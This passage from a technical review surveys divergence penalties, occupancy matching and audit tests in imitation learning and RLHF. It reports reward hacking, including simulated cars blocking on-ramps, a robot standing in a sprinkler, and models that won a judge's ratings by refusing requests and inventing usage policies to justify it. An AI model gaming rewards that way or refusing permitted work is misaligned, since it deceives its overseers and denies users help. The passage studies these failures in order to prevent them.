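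*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any Rényi budget of order above 1 limits the rise in average reward if large rewards become rare at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not those that shrink like 1/t³. Under a KL budget, the best policy gives each text a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. If the budget is Rényi of order 2, the probability instead grows in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and is zero for texts below it.

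Best-of-n sampling by itself somewhat limits divergence from the reference model, because picking the best of n answers cannot make any answer more than n times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, but with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. They found a similar pattern when a policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model scored highly.

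The researchers created the heavy tails deliberately and acknowledge that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also used the same penalty weight throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the stability may come simply from a stronger penalty.

### Comparing visited states as well as actions

Staying close to a reference policy on each decision may not be enough for an agent that makes many decisions. A divergence of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats over a thousand decisions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. At each step, the trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than a safe policy would, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

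Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the policy's own visits, minus 1. Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so both penalise extreme ratios heavily.

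They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation of r with the true reward across the reference policy's visits. If each gain over the reference policy is measured in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If r is 0.5 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.07, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The bound also requires that the policy visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone, with almost no exceptions, cannot give a general guarantee of this kind.

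They tested the penalties in five environments where maximising the proxy causes trouble:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars raise it by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear and leaves other drivers stuck.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- The insulin pump's proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
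- A chatbot trains on a small reward model, and a larger one provides the true reward.
- A robot on a grid should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
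|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The largest practical difference was in the insulin task. The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but left the policy no better than the reference, whereas the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. Comparing visited states seems to matter more there than the choice of divergence, because a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are the same, and chi-squared's small lead is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

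These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which developers could not choose this way without knowing the true reward. The bound suggests a strength, but that strength depends on r, which is also unknown. Occupancy is also too hard to calculate directly in a large environment, so the method trains a critic to estimate it, as GAIL does. The method can therefore miss differences that the critic does not detect.

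Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, regard the guarantee against the worst possible reward as weak. They train the policy directly against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, which leads to a revised bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r at 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But no bound of this kind covers states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

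### KL penalties in recent training

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty on tasks where a program can check the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and that the recent models GLM-4.5 and Olmo do not use it on such tasks. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

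Their alternative steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy would lower the score a lot. They argue that such peaks often reflect a flaw in the reward, such as a judge that gives high marks to a wrong answer with unusual formatting. In their experiments, this method did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, a checking program or a judge. It does not address a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

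*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can exploit a faulty reward but leaves the fault in place. The paper proposes correcting the reward instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that token-level penalties reduce reward hacking considerably but also restrict useful changes. It instead penalises outputs that are unusual in the reward model's internal representation, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

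In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also left out the KL penalty by default, because they had not found that it improved performance. They trained models on scores from small language-model judges and evaluated the models with a much larger judge. When the small judge gave its score without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the larger judge's fell.

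Models trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring learned to earn high ratings from the larger judge by refusing a request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash this way on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

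## What stronger matching costs

A learner has to estimate a target from demonstrations before matching it. Stricter targets take more demonstrations to estimate and more samples to check afterwards, and some methods also need access to the environment or the expert. Even a perfect match limits the learner to the expert's performance.

### Estimating the target

Suppose the demonstrations are independent and each yields a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a trip spent speeding. The variance of such a number is at most 1/4, so the average over N demonstrations has an expected error of at most 1/(2√N), and 100 demonstrations are enough to keep the expected error at or below 0.05.

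Estimating more averages from the same demonstrations increases the largest error only slightly. With k averages and N demonstrations, the expected largest error is at most √(ln(2k)/(2N)), so about 1,520 demonstrations are enough to keep it to 0.05 across 1,000 averages.

Matching a full distribution takes far more samples. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) considers the simplest estimate, which sets each outcome's probability to its observed frequency. With S outcomes and N samples, the absolute errors in the probabilities add up to at most √((S − 1)/N) on average, and the total variation distance is half that sum.

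| Target | Demonstrations needed for error ε | For ε = 0.05 | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 1/(4ε²) | 100 | 4 times as many |
| 1,000 averages | ln(2k)/(2ε²) | 1,520 | 4 times |
| Distribution over 1,000 outcomes, total variation | (S − 1)/(4ε²) | 99,900 | 4 times |
| Distribution in 3 dimensions, Wasserstein | about 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 8 times |
| Distribution in 10 dimensions, Wasserstein | about 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion | 1,024 times |

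Matching in total variation requires many demonstrations because it covers every possible event, and 1,000 outcomes can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ events. For S outcomes, we set k = 2^S in the formula for k averages. The logarithm is then roughly 0.69 × S, so the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

Han and colleagues also prove that no estimator is reliable in the worst case with far fewer than S samples. Eight tokens of text allow about 10⁴⁰ continuations, so collecting enough samples for the worst case is impossible. Real text is easier, because a few continuations of a prompt often hold most of the probability. Han and colleagues therefore also study distributions with limited entropy and any number of outcomes. For these, the worst-case error with N samples shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln N, so halving it requires squaring N. At an entropy of 1 nat, roughly that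 of a choice between three equally likely texts, an error of 0.05 can still take about 485 million samples. The hardest distributions spread a little probability over a huge number of rare outcomes.

The Wasserstein figures ignore constants and assume that no two outcomes are more than 1 apart. In d dimensions, every likely outcome needs a sample nearby, which takes about 20^d samples for a spacing of 0.05. Weed and Bach (2017) prove in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the relevant d is the dimension of the data rather than of the space around it. If a robot has 30 sensors but its gait varies in only three ways, the number of samples needed is closer to that for three dimensions. A return is a single number, which helps explain why Lazzati and Metelli's bound for matching returns alone grows only as 1/ε².

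### Checking for rare behaviour

If a policy does something with probability p, the chance that N independent samples contain no example of it is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that the behaviour is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1/10,000:

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

The general rule is about 3/p samples without an occurrence. If the behaviour turns up once, the same confidence takes about 47,000 samples.

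Current tests of language models are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, so a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result 73% of the time. A model that gives one once in 10,000 prompts would get a clean result on the largest set 81% of the time.

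These figures assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the situations the model will encounter. Thirty thousand answers to the same hundred prompts give little evidence about how the model will behave on a new prompt, even if none of them shows a failure.

### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Testing whether a policy's distribution equals the expert's doesn't require learning either one. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) shows how many samples this saves. Its tests distinguish equal distributions from ones at least a set distance apart, and are right at least two thirds of the time. The table ignores constants and gives the figures for a million outcomes and a total variation distance of 0.05. In the formulas, n is the number of outcomes and ε is twice the total variation distance, here 0.1.

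| Task | Samples, in order of magnitude | For a million outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the distribution | n/ε² | 100 million |
| Test whether two unknown distributions are equal | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε² | 215,000 |
| Test whether one distribution is uniform | n^(1/2)/ε² | 100,000 |

The test for two unknown distributions counts how often each outcome appears in the two samples. If it appears X times in one and Y times in the other, it adds

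((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

to a total that averages zero when the distributions are equal. An outcome with counts of 6 and 2 adds 1, and one with counts of 4 and 4 subtracts 1. An outcome that appears only once adds nothing, so the test learns only from repeats.

Lowering the failure rate takes fairly few extra samples. In *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020) found how slowly the required number of samples can grow as the failure rate falls. By their formula, cutting the failure rate from a third to one in a million takes about three times as many samples in this example. Repeating the simpler test and taking a majority vote would take about 13 times as many.

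The reduction in samples mostly disappears if the test has to tolerate small differences. Trained policies almost never equal their targets exactly, so the useful question is usually whether the two are close or far apart. Chan and colleagues report that answering it for a fixed distance takes on the order of n/ln n samples, nearly as many as learning the distribution.

### Auditing language model APIs

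Many companies sell access to the same open-weight language models, and customers see only the text. A provider can save money by compressing the model without telling them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting this as a test of whether the provider's output distribution equals the one from running the published weights.

Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token texts. Samples hardly ever repeat, so a test that relies on exact repeats has little evidence to use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin instead count the positions at which two texts have the same token, then check whether texts from the same source agree more often than texts from different sources. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

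This test compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model writes AA or BB with equal probability and another writes AB or BA with equal probability, they never write the same text. The test still can't distinguish them, because both write A half the time at each position.

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Checking accuracy alone would have missed some differences. In one comparison on coding problems, two versions of a model both solved fewer than 10%, but one wrote plausible code that was wrong and the other wrote nonsense.

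Honest providers also change the output, for example by choosing another sampling temperature or adding a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted the 2024 test to accept a range of legitimate settings, but the adjusted test never detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a different model.

Their own test measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model, rather than comparing whole distributions. It then adjusts the temperature so that the batch as a whole looks typical, and counts the responses that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each honest provider in at most 7% of audits. But when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer with ordinary user settings, the test detected nothing, even with 400 requests. *Referential Security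 as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tests of outputs alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

### When a closer match to the data is worse

Demonstrations are a sample of the expert's behaviour, so a learner that matches them too closely also reproduces the sample's random variation. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) prove in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* that this overfitting can make a learner choose actions the expert never takes.

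The proof uses a problem with two states. With 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, an episode starts in state 1 with probability 0.99 and in state 2 with probability 0.01. The expert's action leads to either state with equal probability, and the episode then stays there. Each of the remaining 99 steps earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. An agent that starts in state 2 can also take a bad action that always keeps it there.

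Suppose that, by chance, 50.5% of the demonstrations end in state 2. About one sample in six is at least this lopsided. The learner can reproduce that figure by taking the bad action whenever it starts in state 2:

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505.

This creates a mismatch in the first step but removes one from each of the other 99, so the match with the data improves. The learner's true return falls by 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5. Behavioural cloning would not make this mistake, because about 100 demonstrations show the right action in state 2.

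Cloning is also weak in states without demonstrations, where it gives the policy no guidance. The table gives the order of the worst-case return gap, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the expert doesn't randomise and there are H steps, S states and N demonstrations.

| Method | Gap | H = 100, S = 2, N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | S × H²/N | 2 | 0.02 |
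| Matching the demonstrations | H/√N | 1 | 0.1 |
| Replay estimation | S × H^(3/2)/N | 0.2 | 0.002 |

More data helps matching least. A hundred times as many demonstrations cut matching's gap by a factor of 10 and the other two gaps by a factor of 100.

Replay estimation, the method that Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues propose, removes much of the sample's luck before matching. It needs an accurate simulator and has five steps:

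1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train a clone on one half, and mark the states in which it reliably knows the expert's action.
3. Run the clone many times in the simulator.
4. Estimate the expert's averages. Use the simulated runs for as long as every state so far is a marked one, and the other half of the demonstrations for everything after that.
5. Train a policy to match these averages.

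The 50.5% came from the environment's randomness, not the expert, and a simulator can sample that randomness as often as necessary. After a million runs, the share of episodes in state 2 would typically be within 0.05 percentage points of one half, so the learner would have almost no reason to take the bad action.

In a test with 12 demonstrations on a simulated robot, replay estimation came close to the expert's return, while ordinary matching made little progress. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues later tuned ordinary matching further and fixed bugs in their implementation of replay estimation. These changes narrowed the gap in the tests with added noise but did not close it. Outside small problems, replay estimation also requires tuning how it decides that the clone is reliable.

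### When access to the expert helps

Training with an expert who answers questions takes more resources than training on a fixed set of recordings. The usual argument for using an expert this way is that the learner sees how to recover from its own mistakes. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another benefit, that the learner can learn with a simpler model.

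A small network may be unable to compute everything an expert does, such as how the expert chooses between equally good actions. It may still be able to compute the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward after each action. Viano and colleagues ask whether a learner can reach the expert's return efficiently when it can represent only one of these things:

| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Questions during training |
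|---|---|---|
| The reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the middle row comes from an algorithm called OVI, which trains the policy for one step of the episode at a time. It runs the learner's policy up to that step and queries the expert for its actions in the states reached. OVI then looks for the value function under which the expert's actions score highest relative to the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function, and repeats. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and does not depend on the number of states. However, the basic version needs 16 times as many queries to halve the permitted error.

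Recorded demonstrations can't replace these questions. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate value functions in which any learner that can't question the expert needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations, where X is the number of states and ε is the error. For a million states and an error of 0.1, that is about 10 million demonstrations. OVI solves the same problems with one question in a state the expert never visits.

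Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough for a learner that chooses actions only by their value. Suppose two actions have equal value in the learner's model, but the expert always takes the first. The learner takes each half the time, and the second leads to a state with no demonstrations. In an example with three states, such a learner loses at least a quarter of a point of return, however much data it has.

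Knowing the reward doesn't help much either. The reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so the learner may again need on the order of X/ε rounds, even if it can query an expert.

In four simple control tasks, the expert's network had 64 units per layer. Behavioural cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was the same size but got worse as it shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer. In a further test, OVI's return approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, but the total variation distance between its episodes and the expert's did not shrink. That problem has exponentially many optimal policies, and OVI needs fewer expert queries because it doesn't identify which one the expert uses. If people later cared about something besides the reward, OVI's training would have done nothing to make the learner match the expert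 on it.

Viano and colleagues note that recordings that cover a wide enough range of states can suffice, though they don't expect this to be common. Otherwise someone has to answer the questions, as with the imitator that asks for help.

### Copying limits improvement

An exact copy of the expert produces the same distribution of episodes, so it crashes as often as the expert and earns the same return. Every objective that rewards closeness to a demonstrator limits, to some degree, how much a policy can improve on that demonstrator.

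The smaller the KL budget, the lower the maximum accuracy a policy can reach. If the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can be correct at most 26% of the time. A budget of 1 nat raises that maximum to 69%, and about 2.3 nats raises it to 100%.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that an imitator can do better than the expert if people know which direction is good for each feature. They assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but they also require that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage,

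max over policies of (min over weights of w · (μ − μE)),

where μ and μE are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. The learner can always get zero by copying the expert, so the best value is never negative. If it is positive, the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

The delivery driver averages 6 km and 4 turns, and the High Street route is 4 km with 2 turns. If both features are costs, High Street is better by 2 under any allowed weights, so the method takes it on every trip. But High Street passes the school, so the true cost rises from 10 to 16. If passing the school were listed as a third cost, any route past it would be worse than the driver's average under some weights, and the method could do no better than copy her. Surpassing an expert therefore requires an even more trustworthy list of features than matching one does.

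### The eight cases compared

The guarantees below hold for an exact match, unless the table states otherwise.

| Case | Statistic matched | Guarantee | Observed or possible divergence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with an aspiration (SatisfIA) | One expected total | The total is right on average if the agent's model of the world is correct | A lottery between an ice age and runaway warming | An accurate model, and planning over every state |
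| Reward matching (Rita and colleagues) | The reward of an example answer | Each text scores the same as its example | Summaries of 138 tokens instead of 40 | One example per prompt, and no credit for beating it |
| Apprenticeship learning (Abbeel and Ng) | Average totals of listed features | Equal expected return if the reward is a weighted sum of those features | Driving past the school on every trip | A complete list of features, and repeated reinforcement learning |
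| Adversarial imitation (Ho and Ermon) | How often each state-action pair occurs, as far as the critic can detect | Equal expected return for every reward on those pairs, if the critic misses nothing | Rare situations that a limited critic overlooks | Practice in the environment, and unstable training |
| Matching of returns (Lazzati and Metelli) | The whole distribution of returns | Equally bad worst episodes under the known reward | The same returns from a route past the school | A known reward, a policy with memory, and more demonstrations |
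| Distributional control (Khalifa and colleagues) | Chosen proportions of content | The right proportions with the least KL divergence from the original model | 36.7% of biographies about women instead of 50%, and possible imbalance within professions | A program to measure each feature, and noisy training |
| Energy-based fine-tuning (Jelassi and colleagues) | Thousands of average features for each prompt | Equal averages of those features | Two models with nearly equal matches that solved 52.4% and 46.7% of coding problems | 36 hours of training instead of half an hour |
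| KL budget (Cohen and colleagues) | The whole distribution, within a limit | Behaviour with probability q can't become certain for less than −ln q nats | A teacher who learned to reply with silence | Lost improvement, and a reference model that has to be safe itself |
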